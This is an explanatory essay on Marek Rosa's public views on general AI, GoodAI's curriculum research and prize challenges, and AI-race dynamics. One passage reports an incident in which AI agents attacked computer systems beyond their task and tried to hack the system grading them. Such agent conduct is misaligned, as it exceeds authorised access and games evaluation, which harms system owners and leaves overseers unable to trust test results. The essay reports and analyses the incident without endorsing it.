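# Marek Rosa's public views on general AI, safety and the AI race

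## Who is Marek Rosa, and why does he want to build general AI?

Marek Rosa is a Slovak programmer, game developer and entrepreneur who works in Prague. He runs Keen Software House, a game studio he founded in 2010. In January 2014 he started the project that became GoodAI, a company that aims to build general AI, meaning AI that can learn and carry out any task a human can. Since 2015 he has argued publicly about how to build such a system and keep it safe.

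### From a game studio to GoodAI

The money came from Space Engineers, a game Keen released in 2013 in which players build spaceships and fly them with fairly realistic physics. Rosa (2022) said in *From Programmer to CEO*, a talk to Czech game developers, that the game had sold more than 4 million copies and brought in over $73 million by June 2022.

General AI was Rosa's older ambition, which he traced to the age of 15 in a statement on GoodAI's website, quoted at the start of AI Business' *Marek Rosa and GoodAI* (2016). Once Space Engineers had earned him enough money, he set up a research team inside Keen and put $10 million of his own into it. On 8 April 2015 he published the first written account of the team, *Introducing our general artificial intelligence project with my personal $10M investment*. By then it had been working for more than a year and had 15 computer scientists and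 engineers. On 7 July, in *Announcing GoodAI* (2015), he presented the project as a sister company to Keen, with himself as chief executive of both.

For years Rosa was GoodAI's only funder. In August 2016, Rosa (2016) wrote in *GoodAI One Year Later* that the company had 30 researchers and that he was prepared to keep adding money so that it always had at least $10 million in reserve. In GoodAI's *Forbes Interview with Marek Rosa* (2023), translated from Slovak, he said that the original ten million was gone and that he had put in another two to four million. Development was costing about $2 million a year, and he was looking for investors who could add $10–20 million. He merged GoodAI into Keen in 2025, according to *My review of 2025 & Plans for 2026* (Rosa, 2026), and a second Space Engineers game and a drone project now take priority.

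### What he means by general AI

Rosa usually explains general AI by contrasting it with narrow AI, which engineers build for one kind of task and which cannot apply its skill to others. In 2017, he gave the technology magazine Red Herring the example of a program that has mastered chess but cannot use any of that skill at Go. In Radio Prague's *GoodAI’s Marek Rosa Part 1*, recorded within a year of the company's launch, he also said that a narrow system cannot ask people for clarification or build one skill on another.

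He gave a fuller definition in *Marek Rosa*, a November 2022 interview with Bromová (2022) for the Prague AI initiative prg.ai. He said that developers of narrow AI know the task in advance and how to measure success at it, while developers of general AI have to assume that the task is unknown, so the system must adapt to whatever comes or invent tasks for itself as preparation. He then slightly qualified the distinction, saying that general AI is in some ways just narrow AI whose task is to improve learning algorithms.

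The remark makes more sense given that Rosa uses "general AI" in two senses. Often he means AI with a human-level range of skills. At other times he means AI that improves itself. In the 2022 talk, he described GoodAI's aim as "general AI or AI to recursively self-improve", meaning AI that designs a better version of itself, which then designs a better one again. A system could have a human-level range of skills and still be unable to redesign itself, and most of what Rosa promises for general AI depends on self-improvement.

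A language model is a program that developers train on a very large amount of text until it can predict what comes next. Rosa described ChatGPT in roughly these terms in GoodAI's *CzechCrunch Interview with Marek Rosa* (2023), and said that prediction alone is not that useful. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, also hired people to question the model and judge its answers, then used those judgements to train it further.

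An agent is a program that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions towards a goal. The agent Rosa had in mind in 2015 would start with almost no knowledge of the world, receive data from sensors, send commands to motors and learn from reward signals. By July 2023, his agents were instead characters in a video game (Rosa, 2023, *Introducing our work on general-purpose LLM Agents*). Their reasoning came from a large language model (LLM), and software around the model stored memories and turned its text into game actions.

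### The public record

Almost all the evidence for Rosa's views comes from Rosa, who was usually promoting something. In the April 2015 post he advertised jobs and told readers that one dollar invested in an AI company could soon be worth millions of times more. When he gave the Forbes interview, he was in San Francisco gauging investors' interest. The press did little independent checking. Wawro's (2015) report on the launch for the trade site Game Developer, *With $10M invested, Space Engineers dev launches its own AI firm*, relied largely on Rosa's own blog. Such material is good evidence of what he argued and when, but not of whether GoodAI's technology worked.

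After the two announcements of 2015, his main public statements were these:

- August 2016: Rosa reviewed GoodAI's first year and described its plans for a "School for AI".
- December 2016: a joint talk with a colleague at NIPS, a large machine-learning conference, by Rosa and Feyereisl (2016), in *Consolidating the search for general AI*.
- March 2017: an 80-minute conversation, Singularity Weblog's *GoodAI CEO Marek Rosa on the General AI Challenge*, about his new prize competition and the curiosity behind it.
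- Late summer 2017: the Red Herring interview, on autonomous weapons and on competition between developers.
- November 2017: Rosa (2017), in *AI Race Avoidance*, called for safety to go to the top of the agenda.
- March 2018: an interview with Tara Chklovski for the education organisation Iridescent, in which he explained why he chose AI.
- November 2022 to April 2023: the prg.ai, CzechCrunch and Forbes interviews, just before and just after ChatGPT reached the public.
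- July 2023: Rosa introduced GoodAI's agents.
- March 2024: Rosa predicted that within five years everyone would be able to employ AI agents from the cloud.
- December 2024: an interview in an academic journal of game studies, by Kabát (2024), in *Games Might Filter Out the Need to Try Everything in Real Life*.
- January 2026: Rosa reported the merger of his two companies.

### Why general AI before everything else

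Rosa told Chklovski that whenever he thought about the future, he came back to the idea that the ultimate intelligence could help people solve all their other problems. Working on space travel made no sense to him, because "if we solve AI, AI will solve space travel." He called general AI a kind of leverage.

1. People want cures for diseases, travel into deep space and an explanation of how the universe came to be. Humans may take too long to find the answers, or the answers may lie beyond human understanding, as he told Radio Prague.
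2. A machine that learns how to learn could build up a human-level set of skills, and people could then set it to work on any of these problems.
3. Its owners could also copy it, speed it up and ask it to design a better version of itself, over and over. In April 2015 Rosa imagined a computer with perhaps a million times human cognitive ability, arriving soon after the process began.
4. Work on any other problem therefore has less potential, and general AI will probably overtake it anyway.
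5. So the best thing to work on is general AI, and the rest can wait.

The argument depends mostly on the third step, self-improvement. Without it, general AI would be a large supply of capable workers, which would be enormously useful but would not make today's physics or medicine pointless. The fourth step depends on timing. In 2015 Rosa expected human-level intelligence to take ten years or more, and a patient with cancer cannot wait that long, although cosmology could without much harm. Rosa also did not think all narrower work was wasted. He told Bromová that researchers in narrow AI were building tools, hardware and science that GoodAI needed.

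Rosa did not fully follow the argument himself. In the 2022 talk, he described a working week with two days for Space Engineers, one for AI in games and two for general AI research. The games paid for the research, so the inconsistency is minor.

Rosa told Chklovski that general AI might be the riskier choice ("Maybe it's more risky, or maybe you never know"), but that the possible outcome could at least "enable everything". He did not say which risk he meant. If he meant the risk of failure, it was easy for him to admit. He was spending his own money, he said in the same interview that he was drawn to problems that are practically impossible to solve, and by 2022 he was reminding himself that it would be okay to lose his company in the attempt.

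The reasoning is weaker on the risk of harm to other people, because it ranks the options by their best outcomes. A proper comparison would multiply the value of success by its probability, subtract the harm from a disaster multiplied by its probability, and check whether the result beats ordinary research. Rosa gave Chklovski no such estimate, although he told her that a heated race might end with people killing each other before anyone had finished the AI. Five years later, in the interview that GoodAI translated, he said the chance that AI kills everyone is as remote as the chance that a meteor does, but he gave no calculation.

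### What has to be true

Rosa assumed that general AI was attainable and that a team should aim at it directly. He admitted to Bromová that many people did not believe it was possible, and that GoodAI could not yet prove its own vision correct. His argument for aiming directly came from programming. In August 2016 he quoted the software author Bruce Tate on the "inventor's paradox", the idea that a general solution is often easier to find than a specific one because it may have a simpler algorithm and a cleaner design. This is a respectable rule for writing code, but nobody knew whether it held for intelligence.

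Events have supported Rosa's belief that general AI is possible more than they have supported this approach to building it. The big advance came from language models, which are trained on a task that sounds very narrow, predicting text. In the CzechCrunch interview that GoodAI translated, Rosa said that ChatGPT may have begun as a tool for text prediction and conversation, but that its real significance was the number of different tasks it could handle.

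People also have to be able to use general AI for good. In the April 2015 post, Rosa made the benefits conditional on safe control and left the risks for careful attention "when the time comes". A reader asked in the comments what would stop the machine from outsmarting every attempt to control it. Another replied that a true AI would see that being nice to humans was the easiest way to reach its goals, and Rosa agreed: "These are exactly my words." But by 2017 he was telling Red Herring that general AI "will have the values of its creator" and that developers must test whether they have got those values right before deploying it. These positions are hard to reconcile, because if intelligence produced kindness by itself, it would hardly matter who built the machine. The later view is more careful, and it gives a reason to worry about who builds general AI first.

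Finally, Rosa's own effort has to make a difference, and GoodAI was small, with 30 researchers in 2016. He told Red Herring that hard work on algorithms and safety raises the chance that "we, or any other good guys" succeed rather than "some villain". On this view, GoodAI doesn't have to build general AI first, because it could help another well-meaning group do so. Much of what Rosa funded outside his own laboratory fits that reading, including the General AI Challenge, with its $5 million fund, and the AI Roadmap Institute, which set out to compare different groups' plans for reaching general AI. He said in the Forbes interview that if GoodAI did build general AI itself, the credit would go to GPT systems (OpenAI's language models) "that we didn't invent".

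### The wording of the mission

GoodAI's mission has gone through several versions, which differ mainly in whether they include "safe" and "as fast as possible". The earliest, which Rosa gave in April 2015, has neither: "build artificial brains, be useful to humanity, and understand the universe." In July the mission sentence was much the same, but in the next paragraph Rosa wrote that he personally wanted to reach the goal as fast as possible because of the good he expected from it. By August 2016 the mission itself was to develop general AI "as fast as possible" to help humanity and understand the universe. Another version adds "safe" before "general artificial intelligence" and keeps the rest, including "as fast as possible".

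Rosa's 2016 wording omits the word "safe", but the omission is not very significant, because one of GoodAI's four working groups was an AI safety team when he published it. The emphasis on speed matters more, since it is in tension with his advice to Red Herring that developers should not deploy powerful AI hastily. Rosa thought the two were compatible. In the same interview, he also urged well-meaning developers not to postpone the work without reason.

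The biographies on Rosa's blog may be newer than the posts they appear under. The one below his July 2023 post includes "as fast as possible" in the mission but not "safe". However, it also lists Charlie Mnemonic, an assistant whose release he announced on 1 March 2024, so it can't be used as evidence of how he described the mission in 2023. In the post itself, he wrote of "beneficial general artificial intelligence".

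Rosa's current blog biography, which appears beside old posts as well as those from August 2026, no longer expresses urgency. He writes that he founded GoodAI to develop AGI, help humanity and understand the universe, as part of a long-term plan to make civilization "stronger, greater, and more resilient". In 2024, he told Kabát that a resilient civilization can grow and withstand shocks while leaving people as much personal freedom as possible.

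## Why did he argue that AI should learn gradually, from a curriculum?

In 2016 Rosa planned to reach general AI by writing a program that could learn skills, then teaching it through a curriculum, an ordered set of training tasks that runs from simple to complex. He expected this to take far less data and computing than leaving the program to work everything out alone. *A Framework for Searching for General Artificial Intelligence* (Rosa and Feyereisl, 2016), written with the GoodAI team, set out the reasoning that November. It contains definitions and arguments but no experiments, and Rosa and Feyereisl called it a work in progress.

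### Intelligence as a search

Rosa and Feyereisl treated every problem as a search for a good solution among all the things a machine could do. They saw intelligence as a tool for finding the best available solution quickly and with few resources. They defined a skill as any assumption about a problem that narrows this search or points it towards more promising areas. This is much broader than the everyday meaning, and includes detecting an edge in an image, using language, and even a rule of thumb that is often wrong. The most useful skill by this definition is the ability to acquire more skills, because each new one can shorten the search for the next.

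Programmers hard-code some skills, which the framework calls intrinsic, and the machine learns the rest. Rosa and Feyereisl compared this with humans, who get a few general predispositions from evolution and learn most of what they know from parents, society and their surroundings. GoodAI would hard-code a few very general abilities, such as reusing old skills. It could not hard-code everything, because the machine would have to cope with situations nobody had foreseen. But it would take too long for the machine to discover every skill by itself.

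Rosa's solution was teaching, which had two parts. In gradual learning, the machine builds complex skills out of simpler ones it already has. In guided learning, a teacher who knows which skills are useful chooses what the machine should learn next. The framework's example is a newborn child with the task of getting to the airport. She will almost certainly never do it by trying things at random, but she has a fair chance if someone first teaches her to crawl, walk and open doors.

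A simple calculation (not in the framework) shows how large the saving could be. Suppose a task needs twelve correct actions in a row, with ten options each time, and the learner gets no feedback until the end. There are a trillion possible sequences. Now suppose a teacher divides the task into four lessons of three actions and rewards the learner after each lesson. Each lesson has only 1,000 possible sequences, so a learner that never repeats a failed attempt needs at most 4,000 attempts in total. The saving depends on the teacher knowing where to divide the task and on the learner still remembering the first lesson when it reaches the fourth.

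Rosa and Feyereisl also favored teaching general skills because nobody has to decide the machine's final goal in advance, just as parents teach a child to open doors without knowing whether she will become a dentist. Rosa and Feyereisl hoped, too, that a machine that had been taught many skills would be less likely to invent a harmful strategy.

Rosa (2017) put the case more strongly three months later in an essay, *The 5 Million Dollar General AI Challenge*. He wrote that without gradual and guided learning, an agent would be "doomed to traverse the search space forever".

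### The School for AI

GoodAI called its curriculum, and the software for teaching it, the School for AI. Lessons took place in a simulated toy world with pictures, simplified physics and simple language. The School would teach general skills and leave out specific facts such as the capital of the Czech Republic. Rosa and Feyereisl described the machine's education in four stages, after a preliminary one in which nobody has written any code:

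1. The machine has only its hard-coded abilities and has learned nothing.
2. A teacher trains it in simple general skills, including basic communication and how the world works. The teacher corrects it through a direct error signal, and it mostly imitates.
3. Once the machine understands language, the teacher can give instructions and feedback in words. The machine learns reasoning and more specialised skills, and starts to explore efficiently on its own.
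4. The machine reaches human level and can work towards any goal. When it has no task from people, it goes on learning and improving itself.

Communication comes early because the team found, while building the School, that it is very hard to explain a task to a machine that shares no language with its teacher.

The School was unfinished, and Rosa and Feyereisl acknowledged that designing and supervising its lessons might take more labour than GoodAI could supply. The order of lessons might also leave the machine with bad habits, just as a child who has learned to walk everywhere may never discover that flying would be faster. And they could not guarantee that the machine would keep working sensibly once its teachers removed the reward signal.

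### How one task builds on another

The General AI Challenge, Rosa's prize competition, used tasks that show the idea on a small scale. GoodAI based them on a set that Baroni, Joulin and colleagues (2017), in *CommAI*, had designed at Facebook's AI laboratory. The environment gives the learner a rule about strings of letters and usually asks whether a particular string obeys it. The tasks get harder in roughly this order:

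- The rule is "AB" and the string is ABAB. The right answer is "true", because the string consists only of ABs. The learner has to store a chunk and compare the string with it.
- The rule is "AB or CD". The learner makes the same comparison, but with two stored chunks.
- The rule is "AB and CF". ABCFABAB passes. ABAB now fails, because CF never appears. The learner still compares chunks, but must also check that it has seen all of them.
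- The rule is again "AB and CF", but the learner has to write a string of its own. ABCF would do.

The letters change from one attempt to the next, so memorising answers doesn't help. At the third step, a learner that reuses its skills only has to find the check for missing chunks. If training on "and" overwrites the comparison skill, the learner has to find both again, and it will fail if the environment returns to the first rule. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Another learner might remember every task but reuse nothing. It would pass the old tasks, but would take as long as a beginner on each new one.

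GoodAI's staff turned these two failures into tests. Feyereisl, Nikl and colleagues (2017), in *General AI Challenge Round One*, a paper that thanks Rosa but does not list him as an author, counted the steps an agent needs to solve a task. Write N(T3) for the steps a beginner needs on a third task, and N(T3 | T1, T2) for the steps needed by an agent that has already learned two others. An agent shows gradual learning if

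N(T3 | T1, T2) < N(T3)

and it avoids catastrophic forgetting if

N(T2 | T1, T2, T3) ≤ c × N(T2 | T1, T2)

where c is a constant belonging to the agent. In words, earlier tasks must speed up the third one, and learning the third must not make the second much slower to solve again. Feyereisl and colleagues acknowledged that the first inequality is only evidence of gradual learning and does not guarantee it. The second is looser still, because they set no upper limit on c. An agent with a large c could forget a great deal and pass.

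### The Gradual Learning round

Rosa opened the first round of the Challenge on 15 February 2017, with $50,000 in prizes. He explained in *First round of General AI Challenge just launched* (Rosa, 2017) that he chose gradual learning as the first subject because he thought other abilities would be easier to add to a system that already had it.

GoodAI kept the environment bare so that entrants could focus on the learning problem. At each step an agent received one byte of data and a reward of −1, 0 or 1, and sent one byte back. It got no signal when one task ended and another began, and it could not ask to see an old task again. GoodAI also wrote a series of easier "micro-tasks" to prepare agents for the Facebook ones. According to the General AI Challenge's published code, an agent by default had to give ten correct answers in a row, within a limited number of questions, to solve one version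 of a micro-task. It then had to repeat this on new versions before moving on.

GoodAI used a secret curriculum for the final evaluation so that nobody could program in the answers. Agents had 24 hours to finish it, and the one that took the fewest steps would win.

The tasks were hard even for people. Frank Buss, a programmer who commented under Rosa's launch post, had failed the simplest one until he read its code. He expected writing the lessons to be harder than developing the AI. Martin Poliak, who worked on the round at GoodAI, agreed that the right curriculum was "half of the problem" and said the team had no lessons yet that led up to its hardest examples. He said some of GoodAI's human testers had also got stuck on the early tasks, although every task had been solved by somebody. This was the labour problem from the framework paper, and it had appeared before any agent entered the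 competition.

More than 500 people from 56 countries registered. GoodAI received 13 submissions, eight of which included working agents. The best agent solved nearly 25% of the tasks, according to GoodAI's *Gradual learning*. None completed the curriculum, so the company kept the $30,000 it had set aside for the fastest agents. GoodAI had made the secret tasks considerably harder by adding a "scrambler" to encourage general solutions. Some agents spent the whole 24 hours on the first task.

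All 13 submissions could still compete for a "best idea" prize. GoodAI's staff read the papers without looking at the agents' scores and shortlisted six. A jury then judged the shortlist, taking the test results into account. It included GoodAI staff, Tomas Mikolov, one of the designers of the Facebook tasks, and Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville. Four designs were so close that the jury named no winner and split the $7,000 second prize among them. The recipients were Dan Barry, a former astronaut; Andrés del Campo Novales, a software engineer and AI hobbyist; Andreas Ipp, a physicist; and Susumu Katayama, an AI researcher. Ipp had the most points and also won a graphics card.

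The round showed that no entrant had a ready solution, but it is weak evidence about whether gradual learning works. Del Campo Novales had found the competition only two months before the deadline and built his entry in his spare time. GoodAI also blamed parts of its own design, including an interface that caused unnecessary technical problems and early tasks that moved on too soon.

Rosa announced in *Results and Evaluation for Gradual Learning Round of the General AI Challenge* (2017) that the gradual learning round would resume in 2018, citing feedback from participants and the finalists' eagerness to improve their agents. GoodAI kept the unsolved tasks secret so that it could use them again. However, GoodAI's *Round results* lists only one further round, on the AI race. Rosa kept recommending gradual learning as a subject. In October 2017, he sat on a three-person panel in Tokyo that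 named it among the problems researchers should work on immediately (Krakovna, 2017, *Tokyo AI & Society Symposium*).

### Meta-AI and Badger

A program that learns from lessons still needs a person to design the way it learns. Rosa hoped to automate that job as well. In 2017 he told Red Herring that GoodAI wanted to develop AI "capable of designing other AIs", which he liked to call meta-AI. This follows from the framework, because if a way of learning is a skill, a machine can search for better ways of learning as it searches for other skills.

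Two years later GoodAI published an architecture with this aim. A Badger agent, as Rosa, Afanasjeva and colleagues (2019), in *BADGER*, described it, contains many small modules called experts. All the experts run the same program, usually a neural network, but each has its own memory. The agent learns at two levels:

- In the outer loop, developers train the shared program on many different tasks. They adjust its weights, the numbers that determine what a neural network does, to reward quick adaptation.
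- In the inner loop, the agent meets a new task and the weights stay fixed. The experts send each other messages and update their memories, and all further learning has to happen there.

Rosa and colleagues hoped the messages would together form a learning method that no programmer had written. Because every expert runs the same program, developers could also enlarge an agent by copying experts, without retraining it.

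The researchers tried this on a guessing game. The agent had to output several hidden numbers and received only a signal showing how far off it was. In one version, only one of three experts got the signal, so it had to pass the information on. When the researchers rewarded the agent for being right at the last step, its guesses swung back and forth until they hit the targets at step 20. When they rewarded speed, it moved to the targets as fast as it could and stayed there. Another version, trained on three to six numbers at a time, still did better than chance with as many as ten, although its accuracy fell.

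The order of training mattered in this last experiment. The researchers first kept each output's label the same for long stretches, then started changing the labels at random. If they skipped this easier stage, the agent got stuck giving the same average value for every output. This is better evidence for a curriculum than anything the Challenge produced, but it comes from one very small problem. Rosa and his colleagues wrote that the research was "still in its infancy".

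### What language models did to the argument

Large language models learned a wide range of skills by predicting text, and nobody first had to break reasoning or translation into hundreds of small lessons. Rosa was therefore wrong to claim that an agent without gradual and guided learning would search forever, at least if "guided" means that a teacher chooses each step.

The mistake is easier to see in the twelve-action example. That learner badly needs someone to divide the task because it gets no feedback until the end, whereas a model that predicts text gets feedback on every word. The model never has to find a single success among a trillion failures, so the main reason for a curriculum mostly disappears.

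On a more generous reading, language models had plenty of guidance, though not in a carefully graded order. Rosa and Feyereisl allowed that the guide could be "a mentor or society", and the text these models learn from is full of solutions that society has already found. This reading supports part of the theory but not the School, whose tasks GoodAI's staff had to write one by one, while the text for language models already existed.

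The School's visual world also turned out to be less important than GoodAI had expected, because text alone was enough to produce very broad abilities. In their December 2016 conference paper, Rosa and Feyereisl compared the School with Facebook's environment, where an agent receives only messages from a teacher. They suspected that relying on language would make it harder to judge which tasks were difficult, but they left open whether an agent needed sensory experience.

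Rosa's claim about data has held up better. He wanted agents that learn new tasks from little data, whereas language models train on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. ARC Prize, which runs competitions on general reasoning, likewise defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills, and warns that unlimited training data lets developers "buy" skill. By that measure, the success of large models doesn't refute Rosa, but it doesn't confirm his method either, because the School produced no general machine to compare them with.

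Curricula are still useful where an agent learns by trial and error and rarely succeeds. Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, studied agents that follow complex instructions in simulated environments. Pairing instructions and environments at random often produced impossible tasks, so they developed ATLAS, which generates a curriculum of both together. Their work supports Rosa's view that choosing the right tasks matters, but software now does much of the choosing that he had assigned to human teachers.

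That leaves learning without forgetting. Researchers call learning that continues after a system is put into use continual learning, and language models have usually done little of it. A developer trains the model, fixes its weights and releases it. The model can still pick up a new task from examples in a conversation, which is quite close to what Badger's experts were supposed to do with fixed weights, but it loses what it picked up once the conversation is no longer part of its input. To make the change last, the developer can train the model further, at the risk of damaging older abilities, or store notes outside the model and feed them back in, as GoodAI later did. Notes are a good way to keep facts, but it is less clear that they can keep a skill that improves with practice.

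Rosa was right that a general AI should keep learning, and language models have not made that aim obsolete. However, he was wrong that gradual learning had to come first. He expected it to make everything else easier to add, but language models gained their broad abilities first, with lasting learning left for later.

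## What did he fear from an AI race, and what did he propose?

Rosa wanted general AI soon, but he worried about what would happen when many others wanted it too. He told Chklovski that an AI race is a contest between people, companies or countries to have the best AI in the world and then use it to do whatever they want. In *Launch of “Solving the AI Race” round of the General AI Challenge*, Rosa (2018) warned that developers might neglect safety or break agreements to put their AI to use sooner, and that the benefits might go to a selected few instead of most of humanity.

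Rosa's other fear was that rivals might kill each other before anyone had general AI. Better safety research would not prevent this, because it could happen without any AI malfunctioning.

The AI Roadmap Institute, which GoodAI founded, held its first workshop on the AI race in Prague on 29 May 2017. *Avoiding the Precipice* (Afanasjeva, Feyereisl and colleagues, 2017) reported the results. Rosa is not among its six authors, but he summarised it approvingly on his blog. He did co-write the report on a workshop in Tokyo that October, as he told readers in *Report from the AI Race Avoidance Workshop, Tokyo* (Rosa, 2017).

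In the Tokyo report, Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership wrote that ordinary progress in narrow AI was unlikely to start a winner-takes-all race. One of their working assumptions was that such a race, over self-improving AI, might begin in about 15 years. They also believed that "at the moment people present a greater risk than AI itself". This was reasonable in 2017, and it fits the fear of a race, in which the first failure is people deciding to skip precautions.

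### Why careful developers might cut safety

Afanasjeva and colleagues cited a mathematical model of this problem from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, and the chance of disaster is 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level.

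Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6. If both choose complete safety, they score −0.2 and −0.4, so the stronger team wins and there is no disaster. But if the weaker team cuts its safety to 0.7, its score rises to −0.1 and it wins, with a 30% chance of disaster. The stronger team can retake the lead by cutting its safety to 0.85, and then the weaker team can cut its safety again.

How far this goes depends on how much each team minds losing, which Armstrong and colleagues called enmity, e. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, so the weaker team has nothing to lose by taking risks. If the teams know each other's capabilities, the cutting stops when the leader's safety is

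s = Δ / e, or 1 if Δ / e is greater than 1

where Δ is the gap in capability between the top two teams. Here the gap is 0.2, which gives these results:

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.2 or less | 1 | 0% |

The stronger team wins in every row, as it would have with complete safety, so cutting safety gains it nothing. The percentages are illustrative, since nobody can measure real capability and safety on one scale.

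The model also links Rosa's two fears. If the losers expect a share of the benefits, they mind losing less, so enmity falls. Rosa and his co-authors wrote that it "needs to be okay to come second". In the model, sharing the benefits would make the race safer as well as fairer.

Openness can make disaster more likely, because a leader that can see a rival close behind has more reason to take risks. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas can be applied to two teams with an enmity of 1, each equally likely to have any capability between 0 and 2. The chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows its own capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if both teams know both capabilities.

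This is awkward for Rosa and colleagues, who wanted developers to be as transparent as possible about their plans and motives. Openness about motives might build trust and reduce enmity, but openness about progress could make the race more dangerous. Afanasjeva and colleagues had warned that some intuitive forms of cooperation might reduce safety. Newer theory gives some support to openness, though. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace.

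### What the workshops proposed

Afanasjeva and colleagues wanted developers to start cooperating where little was at stake commercially, for example in developing talent, so that they could build trust before attempting anything harder. Safety research would be open, and anyone could get free, anonymous advice from a kind of "AI safety helpline" without revealing what they were building. New members could join alliances gradually.

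These measures would make safety cheaper and easier, which would help a developer that wants to be careful but doesn't know how, or is afraid of giving away secrets by asking. They would do much less to stop a developer that knows which tests to run but skips them to save three months.

In his November 2017 post, Rosa asked what to do about people who refuse to cooperate, and how to get the winner of an AI race to honour its earlier agreements. He left both questions open. The second is especially hard because a company with a self-improving AI might no longer need anything from its former partners.

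The Tokyo group suggested that developers write rules as if they did not expect to be first, or to be involved at all, so that they would have a reason to protect everybody else. The group thought competition could be useful and did not want to abolish it, and it was wary of strict regulation. Rosa and his co-authors compared excessive rules to a total ban on alcohol, which can push the activity into illegal areas.

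Rosa also attended a workshop in Berlin in June 2018. According to GoodAI's unsigned *Report from Future with AI Workshop, Berlin* (2018), businesses and states would probably cooperate for a share of the wealth and knowledge that AI could generate. A share may persuade a developer that expects to lose the race, but it is less persuasive to one that expects to win and keep everything.

### The "Solving the AI Race" contest

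Rosa also proposed asking the public for solutions. He and his Tokyo co-authors argued that an open search would build trust and bring in people from outside the small AI safety research community. From January to May 2018, the second round of the General AI Challenge invited policies, analyses and other written proposals for dealing with the race.

The contest drew 194 registrations from 41 countries and 59 submissions, Rosa (2018), in *Solving the AI Race finalists*, reported. GoodAI's staff read them all and gave the judges an anonymous shortlist. The judges were Rosa, the AI researchers Virginia Dignum and Roman Yampolskiy, Danit Gal of Keio University and the investor Rodolfo Rosini. They gave each proposal from 0 to 3 points on five criteria:

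- its potential to improve humanity's chances of a good future
- how practical it was
- whether the developers and governments involved would accept it
- how ethical it was
- whether anyone had suggested it before

Three top entries won $3,000 each and three runners-up won $2,000 each. Ehrik Aldana won a top prize for a theory of international coordination that covered how countries perceive the benefits and harms of AI and how the gains are distributed. Among the runners-up, Gordon Worley proposed that developers regulate themselves, and Morris Stuttard and Anastasia Slabukho proposed a guild of AI engineers.

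The judges concluded that no entry was a complete and robust solution. Rosa wrote that the next round would probably set concrete targets and test how robust the proposals were. But GoodAI's *General AI Challenge* records no third round, and the cash prizes for the first two totaled $22,000 of the $5 million fund.

Some of the ideas did spread further. According to GoodAI's *Solving the AI Race*, five of the winners discussed their proposals at a conference in Prague that August. Yampolskiy also invited the entrants to submit papers to a journal's special issue. The clearest later trace is in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), which cited the Tokyo workshop's report as one of three sources for its statement that an AI race had begun.

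A citation in an introduction is a small effect, but the paper is relevant to Rosa's worry about excessive regulation. In Han and colleagues' model, developers who skip safety work move faster but may lose everything in a disaster. Suppose skipping it makes them 1.5 times as fast and the prize is close. Developers as a group then do better with safe development once the risk of disaster exceeds 33%, but they don't adopt it on their own until the risk exceeds 78%. Regulation helps between those figures, but enforcing safety below 33% makes the group worse off. The calculation covers only the developers, so it leaves out any harm to the rest of humanity.

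### His views on safety in 2017

Cooperation alone would not make general AI safe, and Rosa described his own approach to safety in an interview with Red Herring. He thought people would teach an AI values much as they taught it skills. They still lacked an algorithm that could learn and keep those values, but he expected gradual learning to provide one. His safety plan therefore depended on the same research as his plan for building general AI, which helps explain why he saw little conflict between the two.

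Rosa's statement that general AI will have its creator's values is too strong, because developers who lack the right algorithm can fail to pass their values on. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, described a recent example in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task without being asked, and tried to hack into the system that was grading them. The incident supports Rosa's advice about testing, but it makes his 2017 judgement that people were the greater risk look dated.

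Rosa also wanted AI to remain a tool, or an extension of human intelligence, and not become "a separate species". That is hard to reconcile with his plan to build a machine that would continue to improve itself when people gave it no task, which a tool does not usually do.

He thought planning for risks was sensible but raising panic was unnecessary, and he complained that some people showed only the hypothetical dangers. But in the same interview, he wanted companies and governments to put policy in place immediately, before they reached a tipping point.

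### Should well-meaning developers hurry?

Rosa advised the "good guys" not to postpone development without reason, but every developer can apply this advice to itself. If two laboratories each believe that they are careful and the other is reckless, neither will want to slow down, and the more they fear each other, the more safety they will give up to stay ahead.

The Tokyo report contains much the same objection. Rosa and his co-authors wrote that a race may develop whatever the participants' motives, and their first example was people who want to build AI as fast as possible to help humanity, which was GoodAI's own mission almost word for word. GoodAI was also another competitor, and in most versions of the Armstrong model, adding teams increases the danger. It was probably too small to frighten the leading teams, but the same advice would apply to a larger company.

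Rosa proposed working quickly but testing carefully before deployment, without getting "carried away by the vision of success". He also told Red Herring that he did not doubt the good intentions of publicly known developers. If they were all good guys, he said, GoodAI did not need to beat them, and if they all felt the same way about each other, there would be little hostility and the race would be fairly safe.

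This is a partial answer at best. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 general AI programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Testing before deployment can also come too late, since the OpenAI agents caused trouble while a system was still grading them. Rosa did not explain what would count as a good reason to delay or who would decide.

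A better argument for his position in 2017, set out in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), is that research on making AI do what people intend depends on having capable systems to study. Amodei similarly wrote that slowing down made little sense even in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. The agents in GoodAI's first contest were weaker still, so researchers would have learned very little from a pause in 2017. By 2026, the same argument supported slowing down. Amodei called current models a gold mine for safety research and wanted more time to study them.

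### The disputes of 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They said that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. Their statement is good evidence for Rosa's fear because they work at these companies, but it does not show that any particular company skipped a safety test.

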